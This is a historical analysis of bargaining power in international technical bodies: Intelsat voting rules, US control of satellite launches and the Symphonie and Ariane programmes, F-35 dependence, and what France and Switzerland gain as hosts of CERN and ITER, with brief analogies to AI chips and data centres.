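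The settlement ended the American veto by letting a proposal also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their voting shares. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could therefore overrule the United States, which needed three other governors to block a proposal. The 40 percent cap, the best-known part of the settlement, would not have ended the veto on its own, because the other members' 60 percent fell short of a two-thirds majority. To pass a proposal by voting share, the United States needed at least three other governors with nearly 27 percent between them.

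Two larger bodies stood above the board. The Assembly of Parties represented the governments, and the Meeting of Signatories represented the governments or telephone operators that had invested. Each member of either body had one vote. The fourth organ was the executive staff.

The United States limited the Assembly's powers. In O'Malley and O'Connell's *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (1968), a set of memos from the White House telecommunications office, O'Connell explained that the United States had proposed an assembly so that small members could "develop some sense of participation". He compared it to a shareholders' meeting and warned that it might become too powerful if votes did not depend on use. The partners got equal votes in the Assembly, but it could mostly only make recommendations on general policy. The board, which had weighted votes,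 kept control of the budget, contracts and satellites. The Assembly did have the final say on the chief executive's appointment and the structure of the staff.

Comsat lost its management role gradually. The agreement came into force on 12 February 1973 and gave Comsat a six-year management contract. At first, a secretary general handled the other administrative work. He could observe Comsat's negotiations of major contracts but could not take part in them, and he had no authority over the company. A director general had to take office by the end of 1976, and Comsat then worked under him until its contract ended in 1979.

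Even then, the agreement required the director general to hire outside firms for technical work as far as practicable. Colino said he negotiated further technical contracts that kept Comsat involved in Intelsat's engineering until 1982. He was also proud of the fee under the six-year contract, which was $800,000 a year on top of a 14 percent return on assets. Comsat's president would have settled for a fee of $200,000.

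### Why the United States gave way

The obligation to renegotiate only partly explains the result. Under Article XV, the interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so a deadlock would have left Comsat with its majority and its role as manager. Comsat's leaders understood this. Colino recalled that when some of them considered rejecting the final text, the chairman answered that the negotiators had already won the company extra years of control by dragging out the talks. The new rules took effect three years later than planned in Article IX. But the obligation did put the subject on the agenda at a fixed date, and Comsat could not use its Committee votes to remove it.

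Historians disagree about whether the loss surprised the United States. Forethought writes that the United States expected the permanent rules to be less favourable. Shifflet argues that the United States meant Comsat to be in charge indefinitely and did not plan for a smaller role. The American papers of 1969 support both views. In them, officials ask for Comsat to remain manager, but the papers also list a draft from the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, titled "Manager - Fall Back Position", which shows that officials had begun to prepare a retreat before the conference opened.

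They had less reason to hold out than in 1964. According to Colino, the government had wanted the veto so that it could make quick decisions and get a global system running. By the middle of 1969, Intelsat covered every inhabited continent. The remaining reason was mostly Comsat's commercial interest in being manager, which the government had never considered essential. Colino remembered senior officials saying in 1964 that Comsat could have the management on its own terms, because it would "hang" itself and lose more within five years than it deserved to.

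The partners, however, had more to bargain with. European governments were developing their own satellites and wanted the right to run a regional system. O'Connell feared that the heaviest users would build their own networks and so endanger Intelsat as a whole. The United States could still refuse to launch satellites for such systems, but a refusal would have given Europe a stronger reason to build its own rockets. The US State Department was also seeking European help with the space programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings, while the two sides argued over what Article XIV of the new agreement would allow regional systems to do. The United States therefore had reasons unrelated to the voting rules to keep its partners content.

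Comsat's conduct probably decided which concession the partners wanted most. Colino thought Comsat's treatment of the Committee had made it certain to lose the management role before the talks began. He believed it could have kept the role longer by making small concessions early, such as giving up the chair or accepting a neutral secretariat for languages and conferences. His view can't be tested, but it fits the outcome. The partners accepted a board with weighted votes and headquarters in Washington but insisted on a staff of their own.

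Comsat and the US government sometimes disagreed. In late 1968 Comsat's representative recommended voting for the European proposal on regional satellites. O'Malley, an official in O'Connell's office, advised the government to instruct Comsat to vote against it. Comsat's partners could not be sure whether a position it took was its own or the government's.

The American position of 1967 would not have protected the veto forever, because the United States had proposed to tie each member's share to its use of the satellites and to adjust the shares every year. The interim rules guaranteed Comsat 50.6 percent however much others used the system, but by 1985 its share had dropped to 22 percent. At that level, Comsat could not have blocked a two-thirds majority alone, even under the American proposal. Colino, by then director general, had opposed the Assembly as Comsat's negotiator. He said it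 was now giving him tremendous support against the United States in a dispute over satellite systems outside Intelsat.

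## Launchers and the Symphonie satellites: leverage from an input only one member has

Comsat lost its majority and later its job as manager, but any new satellite still needed a rocket. Most communications satellites at the time used geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same spot on Earth. In the 1960s only the United States could offer Western governments a launch to that orbit, so a European government that wanted its own satellite system needed American help even if the Intelsat agreement allowed the system.

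Rockets were therefore a bottleneck input, as advanced chips and the machines that make them may be for AI. The supplier of such an input can attach conditions to its sale, even on matters where it would lose a vote. Its partners can accept the conditions, drop the project or build a substitute. They have a reason to build one if the conditions hurt them more than the cost and delay of a substitute would.

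### The rules for American agencies

In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson approved a policy on foreign communications satellites recommended by O'Connell, his telecommunications adviser. Bundy (1965), the national security adviser, circulated it to NASA, the Federal Communications Commission and three departments in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*. The policy barred American agencies from giving help that would significantly promote another country's communications satellite system. They could consider requests for satellite or rocket technology only if the recipient promised in writing to use it in line with Intelsat's rules. For military needs, the United States would offer its allies a share in its own satellites.

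Six European countries and Australia had already founded the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build a rocket, but it too depended on American consent. In June 1966 a European report accused the United States of offering joint space projects to protect its monopoly in communications satellites. The Department of State (1966) told its embassies to answer with a list of American favours. ELDO existed only because the United States had let Britain share the technology of its Blue Streak missile, and the United States had licensed exports of fuel for ELDO's rocket stages. The department meant the list to reassure the Europeans, but the United States could have refused any of these favours.

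The next month the president approved a more generous offer to ELDO. Bundy's successor, Rostow (1966), passed it on in memorandum 354, *U. S. Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*. NASA would train ELDO's managers, open its test facilities to them and set up an office to speed up their requests. The United States would also share technology from its Atlas rocket case by case and advise on how to put satellites into synchronous orbit, which communications satellites need. In return, governments had to agree not to use the help for nuclear missiles, pass it to other countries without American permission, or use it for communications satellites outside Intelsat and the American military system. The last condition prevented ELDO from using American help to launch a rival to Intelsat.

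Besides seeking commercial advantage, American officials hoped that a civilian rocket under international control would absorb money and engineers that France, in particular, might otherwise put into nuclear missiles.

In July 1967 the president approved a milder version of the 1965 policy, which Rostow (1967) sent to the agencies as *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*. It began with a commitment to international cooperation in space, and it stated that agencies "may decline" to help, whereas the earlier policy had required them to refuse. The restrictions still covered satellites, rockets, detailed drawings, production methods and launches whenever the United States judged that a country would use them in a way that conflicted with a single global system. Officials did not have to believe an applicant's account of its intentions. The limits applied to launches "for either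 experimental or operational purposes", so even a test satellite needed American approval.

American officials made these rules by interpreting the Intelsat agreement themselves, and they enforced them through export licences. Intelsat's members had not voted for any of them. Some American officials saw the danger in this, and a NASA memorandum of April 1966 warned that Intelsat's health depended partly on whether its main partners felt like partners and not puppets.

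### Symphonie, 1967 to 1975

In June 1967, according to Venditti's *Europeanization of Space* (2019), France and West Germany agreed to build Symphonie. They merged two national projects into one design for a pair of satellites that would relay telephone calls, telexes, data, radio and television. Badenoch writes in *The unfinished Symphonie* that they first designed it as a competitor to Intelsat. Its supporters also hoped to give French and German firms a lead in later European contracts and to strengthen Europe's bargaining position in the Intelsat talks that opened in 1969. They wanted to find out, too, whether the United States would launch a European commercial satellite.

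Venditti writes that most participants at a 1967 conference in Rome were hostile to Symphonie, which they thought would duplicate joint European work and overpower the industries of smaller countries.

In 1968 Symphonie's directors asked NASA for two launches. NASA replied in October that it would provide them for a fee if the two sides could agree on "the experimental character of the project". This meant the satellites could carry tests and demonstrations but no regular commercial traffic, government traffic or broadcasts. Any later use of the system would have to comply with Intelsat's rules. The directors took the reply as a refusal to launch a working commercial system and chose ELDO's planned Europa II rocket instead, although it was more expensive and less certain to be ready.

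Europa II exploded soon after its launch on 5 November 1971, and its cancellation in April 1973 left Symphonie without a rocket. The directors then approached both superpowers. Interkosmos, the Soviet programme for cooperation in space, did not object to launching Symphonie but could not do it before 1976, which was too late. The United States could offer a date in 1975.

After long negotiations, France and West Germany reached an agreement with the United States in June 1974. The two European states confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised that, if it became operational, they would follow any decision made in Intelsat. The United States launched the two satellites from Cape Canaveral in December 1974 and August 1975.

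How strict these terms were is still disputed. Badenoch writes that the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended any hope of competing with Intelsat. On a milder reading, the two governments had agreed only to let Intelsat decide on commercial use, so they could still have asked for its approval. Either way, they accepted in 1974 roughly the conditions they had tried to escape in 1968. The United States got its way because the European rocket had failed and the Soviet one would have come too late.

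### The quarrel over Article XIV

While Symphonie still had no launcher, Intelsat's members were negotiating their permanent agreement. The United States at first opposed separate regional satellite systems, but Article XIV of the 1971 agreement allowed them if they were technically compatible with Intelsat and did it no significant economic harm. Intelsat could issue a recommendation on each proposal. *United States-European space cooperation in the post-Apollo programme* (Sebesta, 1995) reports that the Americans had wanted these recommendations to be binding, with sanctions for members that ignored them, but got neither.

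The United States controlled launches, which gave it another chance to enforce the recommendations. In September 1970 Théodore Lefèvre, a Belgian minister who led the European Space Conference, went to Washington to ask for guaranteed launches. The Americans said they would launch European satellites for any peaceful purpose, including commercial competition with American firms. In return they wanted Europe to pay at least 10 percent of the cost of developing NASA's new space transport system, which included the Space Shuttle. At the time, that share was about $1 billion over ten years.

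The offer had an exception for communications satellites. On 2 October Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote to Lefèvre that the United States would launch them if Intelsat made "no negative finding", regardless of how the Americans had voted. The Europeans took this to mean that a proposal would fail only if two thirds of the members voted against it. On 5 February 1971 Johnson wrote again to say that the United States now required two thirds to vote in favour.

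Intelsat had 77 members at the time, so a two-thirds majority took 52 votes if every member voted. The table shows what each position meant in that case.

| Members in favour | October 1970 | February 1971 | September 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 or more | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 26 to 51 | Launch | No assurance | Depends on the American position |
| 25 or fewer | No assurance | No assurance | Depends on the American position |

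Between October and February, the number of supporters that Europe needed rose from 26 to 52 under a new interpretation of the draft Article XIV, which was vague enough to allow either reading. Comsat and American aerospace companies had pressed for the change. George Low, NASA's acting head, warned that the change would end any chance of European participation in the new space programme unless the United States promised in advance to support the European system in Intelsat. Lefèvre replied that neither the joint preparatory work nor the wording of the article supported the new interpretation.

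The September position came out of an argument inside the US government. Low recorded the argument in NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971), a memorandum on a meeting with Henry Kissinger that August. Johnson proposed to guarantee a launch if two thirds of Intelsat approved it or if the United States did not object. The president's science adviser, Edward David, and the head of the White House telecommunications office, Clay Whitehead, called this a "blatant U.S. veto". They also wanted to sell Europe rockets that it could launch from its own soil for any peaceful purpose. Johnson answered that Comsat and Senator John Pastore would not accept that.

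Johnson's letter of 1 September 1971, which NASA later published, was a compromise. Launches no longer depended on a European contribution to the Shuttle. Europe could buy American rockets and launch them outside the United States, as long as it did not pass them to other countries. But Johnson kept most of his formula for communications satellites. The United States expected to launch systems that it had supported in Intelsat, even if Intelsat did not recommend them favourably. It would decide for itself whether to launch other systems that lacked a favourable recommendation.

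This was weaker than a complete veto, because 52 members could commit the United States to launching a system it disliked. If fewer members supported a system, the United States could decide for itself whether to launch it. Johnson added that the United States expected to support the sample system the Europeans had presented, because it would do Intelsat only slight economic harm.

That support depended on which countries the satellites would serve. The Europeans wanted to cover the whole European Broadcasting Area, which included North Africa, much of the Middle East and the western Soviet Union. In June 1972 Johnson told them that the United States would not support such wide coverage. By then the United States was negotiating over the coverage of a European system for which it would supply only the rockets.

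The White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* (1972), which President Nixon announced on 9 October, extended the 1971 assurances to all countries. The United States would launch satellites at the customer's expense and without discrimination if they were for peaceful purposes and consistent with international agreements. European officials thought the policy made Intelsat's recommendations binding in practice, while American officials stressed that they had kept their discretion.

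In negotiating the text, the United States had failed to give the recommendations binding force. Its launch policy gave them much of that force anyway, at least for any government that needed an American rocket. The conflict is well documented, because the letters and the August memorandum predate the 1972 policy and record what each side wanted. The case shows American influence over what the Europeans planned, but not a refusal to launch a finished satellite.

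The United States set similar conditions for Japan. Under *National Security Decision Memorandum 306*, it would try to limit exports of satellite technology to the level already in orbit in 1969, and Japan would need American approval to launch satellites for anyone else. Such conditions let a supplier share its technology without creating a competitor. The directive behind Nixon's announcement stayed in force until August 1982, when *Space Assistance and Cooperation Policy* replaced it.

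### How much the launch conditions explain Ariane

In July 1973 the European Space Conference approved a new rocket, Ariane. It first flew on 24 December 1979, eleven years after NASA's reply about Symphonie, and by the mid-1990s it had most of the world's commercial launch market. The United States had used its control over launches to protect Intelsat, and it eventually faced a rival in launches as well.

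Some of the people involved thought American policy caused this. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, later wrote that France could never have won approval for Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. In March 1970, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, warned a Senate committee that arbitrary limits on launches could push Europe toward independence for political reasons, even where the technical or economic case was weak. Sebesta thinks the American attitude to Symphonie probably helped persuade some governments in 1969 to support studies of Europa III, a larger rocket. In November 1970, François-Xavier Ortoli, the French industry minister, argued that Europe should not build satellites that an outsider might decline to launch.

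But France wanted its own rocket before it had any American policy to resent. ELDO's members signed its founding convention in 1962, three years before the first American directive. In a 1970 paper that Venditti quotes, a French ministry explained that France had considered work on rockets indispensable because it was unrealistic to develop satellites without the means to launch them.

The other European governments faced the same American conditions but drew different conclusions. In November 1970 only France, West Germany and Belgium supported the whole European rocket programme. Britain voted against it, and Italy preferred to rely on American rockets. *ESRO's Telecommunications Programme and the OTS Project (1970-1974)* (Russo, 1994) describes Britain as the leader of a camp worried about cost and France as the leader of an opposing camp worried about autonomy. After Europa II exploded,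 even West Germany backed away from an independent rocket, although it had just seen how uncertain American launches were.

European industry had its own reasons for wanting a launcher. In March 1971 Yves Demerliac, who ran Eurospace, an association of European aerospace firms, complained about their share of Intelsat contracts. He said the only remedy was for Europe to develop complete regional systems, and he wanted an independent rocket to go with them. Better American launch terms would not have satisfied the firms, because they wanted the work of building the systems and the rocket.

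A decision of December 1971 gives a rough idea of what independence was worth to European governments. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which built satellites, agreed to prefer European rockets as long as they cost at most 25 percent more than foreign ones. If the United States refused a launch, that limit would no longer apply, and ESRO would pay the full cost of producing the European rocket and, if necessary, of developing it.

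The votes for Ariane came from a bargain in 1973, in which West Germany got Spacelab (a European laboratory that would fly in the Shuttle), Britain got a satellite for communicating with ships, and France got Ariane. American launch policy alone probably did not cause the decision, but it gave the French a strong argument, and without it the bargain might have failed. The United States had also become less concerned about stopping a European rocket, because it expected the Shuttle to make conventional rockets obsolete.

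Europe has had to rely on American rockets again since developing its own. In 2024, it launched four of its Galileo navigation satellites on SpaceX rockets because Ariane 6 was late and Russian rockets were no longer available.

### The F-35 and its American updates

The F-35 fighter aircraft raises the same issue today. The United States developed it with eight partner countries. They paid part of the cost, and their companies make some of the parts. The partners own their aircraft, but they depend on the United States for software updates, many spare parts and help with mission data, the files that let an aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles.

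In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles. Turkish firms were making hundreds of F-35 parts at the time, but Turkey never got to take home the aircraft built for it. American officials said the other partners agreed with the decision, so the case does not show that the United States can override most of them.

In March 2025 the United States temporarily stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence, and European politicians began to ask whether it could disable their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no "kill switch". Belgian and Swiss defence officials also rejected the idea, and its proponents produced no public evidence.

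The denials left open what would happen if the United States stopped sending updates and parts. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested that users could "jailbreak" the aircraft's software like an iPhone's, but did not explain how. Even if they could, they would still need spare parts. A country that lost American support could probably keep flying for a while with the parts and data it had, but fewer of its aircraft would be fit to fly over time.

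## What the host state gains at CERN and ITER

Europe ended its dependence on American launches by building its own rocket. Partners in a laboratory do not have a similar option, because they cannot move the facility to another country. The host state might therefore seem to have more power over them than any supplier would.

A host state can gain spending, contracts, jobs, influence over the staff and its leaders, and legal or physical power over the site. Contracts and jobs make the host richer but do not necessarily give it any say in the project's decisions. There is enough documentation on CERN and ITER (an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France) to assess each of these gains separately.

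### Votes and contributions at CERN

CERN has 25 member states and straddles the border between France and Switzerland. Each member has one vote in the Council, which approves the programme and the budget. Appointing a director-general requires the votes of two thirds of all members.

CERN members' contributions depend on national income. The *Scale of contributions for 2011* used each member's average net national income over three years, converted into Swiss francs. The Council can cap what one member pays, traditionally at 25 percent. In 2026 CERN is charging Germany 20.4 percent, Britain 15.1 percent, France 13.0 percent and Switzerland 3.8 percent. France and Switzerland, the two hosts, together have 2 of the 25 votes and pay less than 17 percent of the budget.

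In CERN's Finance Committee, the outcome of a vote depends partly on how much the member states contribute. Changes to the financial rules need the support of two thirds of the members in the Council, and in the Committee the supporters must also provide 51 percent of the contributions (CERN, 2017). Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5 percent, so even these three could not quite block a change through their contributions alone.

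### How CERN measures what each member gets back

CERN's purchasing office checks whether each member's firms win a fair part of the work. According to CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025*, a member's return coefficient for supplies is

its share of CERN's spending on supplies ÷ its share of the contributions

over the previous four calendar years. The calculation leaves out electricity and other utilities, goods from non-member states, purchases with outside money and orders below 2,000 Swiss francs. A full member is "well balanced" if its coefficient is at least 1.0. For long-running services on the site, such as cleaning and maintenance, the target is only 0.4, presumably because local firms have an advantage that no rule can remove.

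*Report on Procurement during the period 1 January to 31 December 2022* (Unnervik, 2023) contains the latest full set of purchasing coefficients. *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN* (Evrard, 2025) gives a similar ratio for staff, comparing each member's share of the staff with its share of the budget.

| Member | Share of contributions, 2026 | Return on supplies, 2019–22 | Return on site services, 2019–22 | Return on staff, 2024 |
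|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3.8% | 5.06 | 9.89 | 2.08 |
| France | 13.0% | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.72 |
| Germany | 20.4% | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Britain | 15.1% | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Multiplying these coefficients by recent contribution shares gives a rough estimate of how much spending went to each host. Swiss firms received about a fifth of supplies spending and French firms about a sixth. The two hosts together received about 70 percent of spending on site services. Switzerland gains far more than France for each franc it pays, even though most of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator, lies under France. The LHC's control room and all its detectors except ATLAS are also in France, according to LHC Closer's *CERN in short*.

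The members' shares of spending must add up to 100 percent, so one member's surplus leaves less for the others. With Switzerland at 5.06, the other members' average coefficient can be at most about 0.84. Most members will therefore miss the target for supplies however carefully CERN spreads its orders.

These figures can overstate or understate what the host states gain. *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, a set of slides by the purchasing chief, Lara, explains that CERN credits site services to the country where the firm is established, so a German company's French subsidiary counts as French. But the coefficient that members argue about most covers only a share of the money. *Considerations on Holistic View of Return* (Hartley) puts that share at 22 percent of the budget in 2023 and notes that local suppliers heavily dominate civil engineering, site services and utilities. When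 CERN held a forum for construction firms in May 2023, 34 of the 48 companies that attended in person were French or Swiss (Lara, 2024, *Report on Procurement for 2023*).

CERN has two main ways of helping firms from "poorly balanced" members, those below the target. One is the alignment rule, which applies to supply contracts above 100,000 Swiss francs. According to *Tips for bidding*, a guide for British firms, if the lowest bid comes from a well-balanced member, CERN negotiates with the next two lowest bidders, provided they are from poorly balanced members. One of them can then win by matching the lowest price. At least 60 percent of the goods must come from poorly balanced members (Davison, 2024, *Procurement Presentation for Polish Industry 2024*).

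The other is limited tendering, in which CERN invites bids from only some members. Until 2024 it could do this only for members with a coefficient below 0.4. A member whose coefficient rose above 0.4 lost its eligibility and could then fall back, which Lara called a "yo-yo effect". In June 2024 the Council unanimously agreed that CERN could restrict a tender to the 12 members with the lowest coefficients if there was enough competition among their firms (Hartley, in *Streamlined procurement now helps us all*). Britain, at 0.50, was on CERN's list of eligible countries but would not have qualified under the old rule.

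These measures have helped the members with the lowest returns but have not removed the hosts' advantage. Five members had a supplies coefficient below 0.4 in the figures for 2019–22, and by 2025 only Norway and Israel did. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, which applies until February 2027, lists France and Switzerland as well balanced in both supplies and site services, and Germany as well balanced in neither. Bastianin and Del Bo found that a registered firm's technology mattered a great deal in winning LHC orders, but that the fair-return rules and a home bias also had an effect. European aircraft programmes have their own versions of fair return, which divide the work more directly.

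### Who works at CERN

French nationals hold a little over a third of CERN's staff posts. This figure is Evrard's ratio of 2.72 multiplied by France's 13.4 percent share of contributions in 2024. Swiss nationals hold about 8 percent of posts, more than German nationals, although Germany pays over five times as much as Switzerland.

Location explains only part of this. Greece (2.61) and Portugal (2.25) have higher ratios than Switzerland, though both are far from Geneva. CERN's salaries probably attract more applicants from countries where engineers earn less. Higher pay at home would help to explain the low ratios of Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries.

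Staff posts also give a state limited influence over the science. At the end of 2019, only 83 of CERN's 2,660 staff were research physicists, and most were engineers and technicians (CERN 2020). Another 12,428 people were "users", visiting scientists from universities and institutes elsewhere who carry out most of the experiments. A large French share of the staff therefore puts French engineers and technicians in charge of much of the work of running the machines, but does not let France choose what to study with them. France has supplied two directors-general, while Britain and Italy have supplied three each.

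Members with few staff have begun to use their money as leverage. Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark together pay almost half the budget, and all have staff ratios below 0.5. In April 2024 Fabiola Gianotti, then director-general, warned that several such members had openly tied their support for CERN's next large collider to staffing, and that this support "might be contingent upon an improvement in their personnel returns".

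CERN responded with a hiring policy, which *Conscious hiring at CERN* (Purvis, 2024) describes for one department. At most half the candidates who reach a selection board for a fixed-term staff post may come from eight overrepresented countries, which include France and Switzerland. The department head must approve any hire from those countries. Posts that need local knowledge, such as knowledge of local legislation, are exempt, so the host states keep an advantage in some of the jobs where it is probably largest.

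### What France and Switzerland can do to the laboratory

Treaties prevent France and Switzerland from treating CERN like a company on their soil. CERN has immunity from jurisdiction and execution, so national courts cannot hear a case against it or seize its property unless it agrees (Carayon 2024, *Doing Business with CERN*). It writes its own rules on purchasing, safety and staff. French and Swiss officials may not enter its premises without the director-general's consent, and its convention forbids staff to take instructions from any government. Under a 2010 agreement, the two countries' radiation safety authorities examine its installations together.

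The hosts still control what surrounds the site, including roads, borders and much of the energy supply. In 2017 CERN bought its electricity from the French company EDF and its heating gas from Geneva's public utility, according to CERN's *2017 procurement report* (2018). A French scheme also let it buy nuclear power at stable, subsidised prices. France ended the scheme at the close of 2025, and CERN had to change how it buys electricity. France was not putting pressure on CERN, since many other French customers lost the same benefit, but the change shows that a host's ordinary policy can affect a laboratory's costs.

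A host has its greatest legal power when the laboratory wants to expand. CERN's proposed next machine, the Future Circular Collider, needs a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long, mostly under France. Even if the Council votes for the collider, CERN cannot dig the tunnel without permits from both hosts. CERN (2024) lists administrative procedures in France and Switzerland among the steps before construction. French law requires a public debate while the project can still be stopped. In June 2026 the Commission nationale du débat public (2026), which runs such debates, told residents that the decisions would come in 2028 or 2029. In Switzerland, a federal plan governs building on CERN's land, and a neighbouring French planning authority, the Pôle métropolitain du Genevois français (2025), submitted an opinion on it.

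Neither government has an obvious reason to refuse. CERN (2026) estimates that the collider would generate 800,000 person-years of employment, though CERN wants the collider built. Hosting has costs too. Cerema (2019), a French public agency, describes how state services in the region began to study France's obligations to CERN as a host and its spending on land and engineering.

No documented case clearly shows France or Switzerland getting its way at CERN against most of the other members. The best-known dispute over hosting went against them. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the LHC, but Germany and Britain refused, arguing that France and Switzerland gained far more from CERN than the others and should pay more. The Council approved the LHC in December, after the hosts agreed to extra contributions. Germany and Britain did not have enough votes for a majority,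 but they paid well over a third of the budget, and the hosts wanted the LHC badly enough to pay for the advantage of hosting.

### How Japan lost the contest for ITER

The members of ITER bargained over the gains from hosting before construction began. Canada offered a site in 2001, and France, Spain and Japan followed. In November 2003 the European Union chose the French site, Cadarache, over the Spanish one. Spain received the headquarters of Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages Europe's contribution, in Barcelona. Canada then withdrew, which left Cadarache competing with Rokkasho, in northern Japan.

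In December 2003, ministers from the six remaining partners split evenly over where to build ITER. Russia and China supported the European site at Cadarache, France, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese site at Rokkasho. Many observers suspected that Washington was punishing France for opposing the invasion of Iraq. A year later, the European governments said they were prepared to start at Cadarache without Japan if necessary.

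In May 2005 Europe and Japan ended their deadlock over where to build ITER by agreeing on what the losing side would get before choosing the host. Each had a reason to make the terms generous, because it might need them itself. On 28 June, in Moscow, the partners chose Cadarache, in France.

| What Japan was to receive | What happened |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the staff posts, for a tenth of the costs | Japanese nationals have held under 5 percent of posts in recent years |
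| Orders from Europe's share of the work, worth about a tenth of construction | Japanese firms made the steel cases for all the main coils, including those that Europe built |
| European support for a Japanese director-general | Two Japanese directors-general in a row, until 2015 |
| Joint research facilities in Japan, with about €340 million from Europe | A large fusion device at Naka, which produced its first plasma in 2023, and research centres at Rokkasho |

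Japan received the benefits that depended on contracts and appointments, but it never filled its share of the staff. Fewer Japanese engineers evidently wanted to move to Provence for several years than the negotiators had expected. A distant partner gains little from reserved jobs if its people do not apply for them. Europeans have held roughly two thirds of the posts.

### Who pays for ITER and who decides

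India joined in late 2005 as the seventh member, and the members signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006. The European Union pays five elevenths of the construction costs, or 45.5 percent. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay one eleventh each, or 9.1 percent. Europe's share will fall to 34 percent once the reactor is operating.

Euratom, the European atomic energy community, holds Europe's seat at ITER, so France shares that seat with the rest of the Union and is not a member in its own right. Yet France directly provides about a fifth of Europe's construction money, roughly what India or the United States owes as a full member. Local authorities around Cadarache promised another €467 million.

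ITER's seven members sit on a Council that must decide the most important matters unanimously, including the choice of director-general, the total construction budget and the cost shares. Under unanimity, a proposal passes in only one of the 128 possible combinations of yes and no votes. On Coleman's measures, each member therefore has complete power to prevent a decision but a power of only 1/127 to initiate one, and Europe's larger contribution does not change either figure.

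On other matters, the members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions. If votes matched the construction shares and a simple majority were enough, Europe would need the support of only one of the other six members to win. Requiring unanimity on the largest questions therefore protects the smaller contributors from a host that pays almost half.

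### Why the central team is weak

ITER's director-general, in Cadarache, is responsible for assembling the reactor but does not buy most of its parts. Members make about nine tenths of their contributions in kind, delivering finished components instead of money. Each member has a domestic agency that places contracts with that member's own firms and pays them. The central organisation is responsible for the overall design. It specifies the components it needs and credits the member with a value fixed in advance, whatever the component costs.

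Governments like this system because they spend their money at home and their firms learn to make fusion technology. To spread that knowledge, the members divide the work of building even single systems. Six of the seven made superconducting material for the main coils, and Europe and South Korea each built part of the vacuum vessel that will hold the plasma.

The same system leaves the centre with little leverage. If a component is late, the director-general cannot withhold payment, because the money never passes through Cadarache. If engineers redesign one part, an agency elsewhere may face a higher bill and refuse to adapt its own part until someone agrees to pay. A member can also stop paying. For 2008 the US Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the government had requested for ITER, and the other members could do little except wait. Comsat had far more leverage as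 Intelsat's manager, because it placed the contracts itself.

The ITER Agreement requires an outside assessment of the management every two years. The 2013 assessment, led by William Madia, was so critical that the members tried to keep it confidential. It recommended replacing the director-general quickly, cutting the number of senior managers and building a culture of working for the project as a whole. Bernard Bigot, a French official who became director-general in 2015, made greater authority a condition of accepting the job. He brought the heads of the domestic agencies into a joint executive board, formed combined teams with the European agency, and obtained a reserve fund so that ITER's central organization could pay for design changes itself.

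These reforms helped, but did not change who bought the components. ITER originally planned to produce its first plasma in 2016, and a revised schedule under Bigot moved this to 2025. In 2022 the organisation disclosed that the first sections of the vacuum vessel did not fit together accurately enough to weld and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. Under the plan it presented in 2024, research would begin in 2034 and the main fusion experiments in 2039, four years later than previously planned, at an extra cost of about €5 billion.

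Europe has paid much of ITER's cost because it supplies the buildings and the largest share of the components. In 2010 its governments capped their spending until 2020 at €6.6 billion, more than twice what they first expected, and they later set aside another €5.6 billion for 2021 to 2027. The European Court of Auditors has repeatedly warned of further increases in its reports on Fusion for Energy. Much of this money goes to European firms, which lowers the net cost to Europe, but a member that wanted only contracts could have got them for less as a partner that didn't host.

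### A regulator that can stop the work

France has one power over ITER that it does not have over CERN. ITER's reactor will use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires the organisation to follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and the environment. The reactor needs French permits, and French nuclear inspectors can examine the site, which is otherwise protected in much the same way as CERN's. Council decisions on these subjects also require the consent of the host party, Euratom.

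In January 2022, the French nuclear safety authority refused ITER's request to weld together the first sections of the vacuum vessel. It had ordered ITER not to do this without its permission, since the step would be hard to reverse. The authority was not satisfied with the estimates of workers' exposure to radiation, the load that extra shielding would place on the concrete base, or the fit of the sections. ITER's managers later withdrew their plan and worked out a more gradual approach to licensing.

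France's regulator had stopped an international project without a vote in the Council, a power no other member's regulator has. But the French government had no known wish to delay ITER, which it had campaigned to host and was helping to pay for. The regulator is independent of ministers, its objections were technical, and the defective parts needed repair anyway. A government with a less independent regulator could use the same legal power to bargain over something unrelated to safety.

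As host, Europe also gave up the right to withdraw from ITER, which the other members gained once the ITER Agreement had been in force for ten years. Europe therefore cannot threaten to leave to win an argument, though the United States can. France must also dismantle the reactor at the end of its life, using a fund that the members will have built up.

The hosts' largest gains at both sites were contracts and jobs. These gave the hosts a reason to keep their partners content, which the partners used to obtain extra payments at CERN and a compensation package for Japan at ITER. The control the hosts gained was mostly the power to refuse permits, for a new tunnel at CERN and for each stage of a nuclear reactor at ITER. Neither France nor Switzerland could use that power to choose an experiment, a contractor or a director-general. It could matter more at a facility that needs continual permits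 for electricity and expansion, as a large data centre might, especially if the host also supplied most of the money and technology.

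## Leadership posts reserved by custom

At some international bodies, one state or group of states effectively picks the head, though no written rule gives it that right. Apart from temporary stand-ins, every president of the World Bank has been an American and every managing director of the IMF a European. By the same convention, the US Treasury nominates the IMF's second-in-command, the first deputy managing director, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Gita Gopinath's departure rekindles debate about US exorbitant influence at IMF* (2025). France and Switzerland, by contrast, host CERN but cannot choose its director-general.

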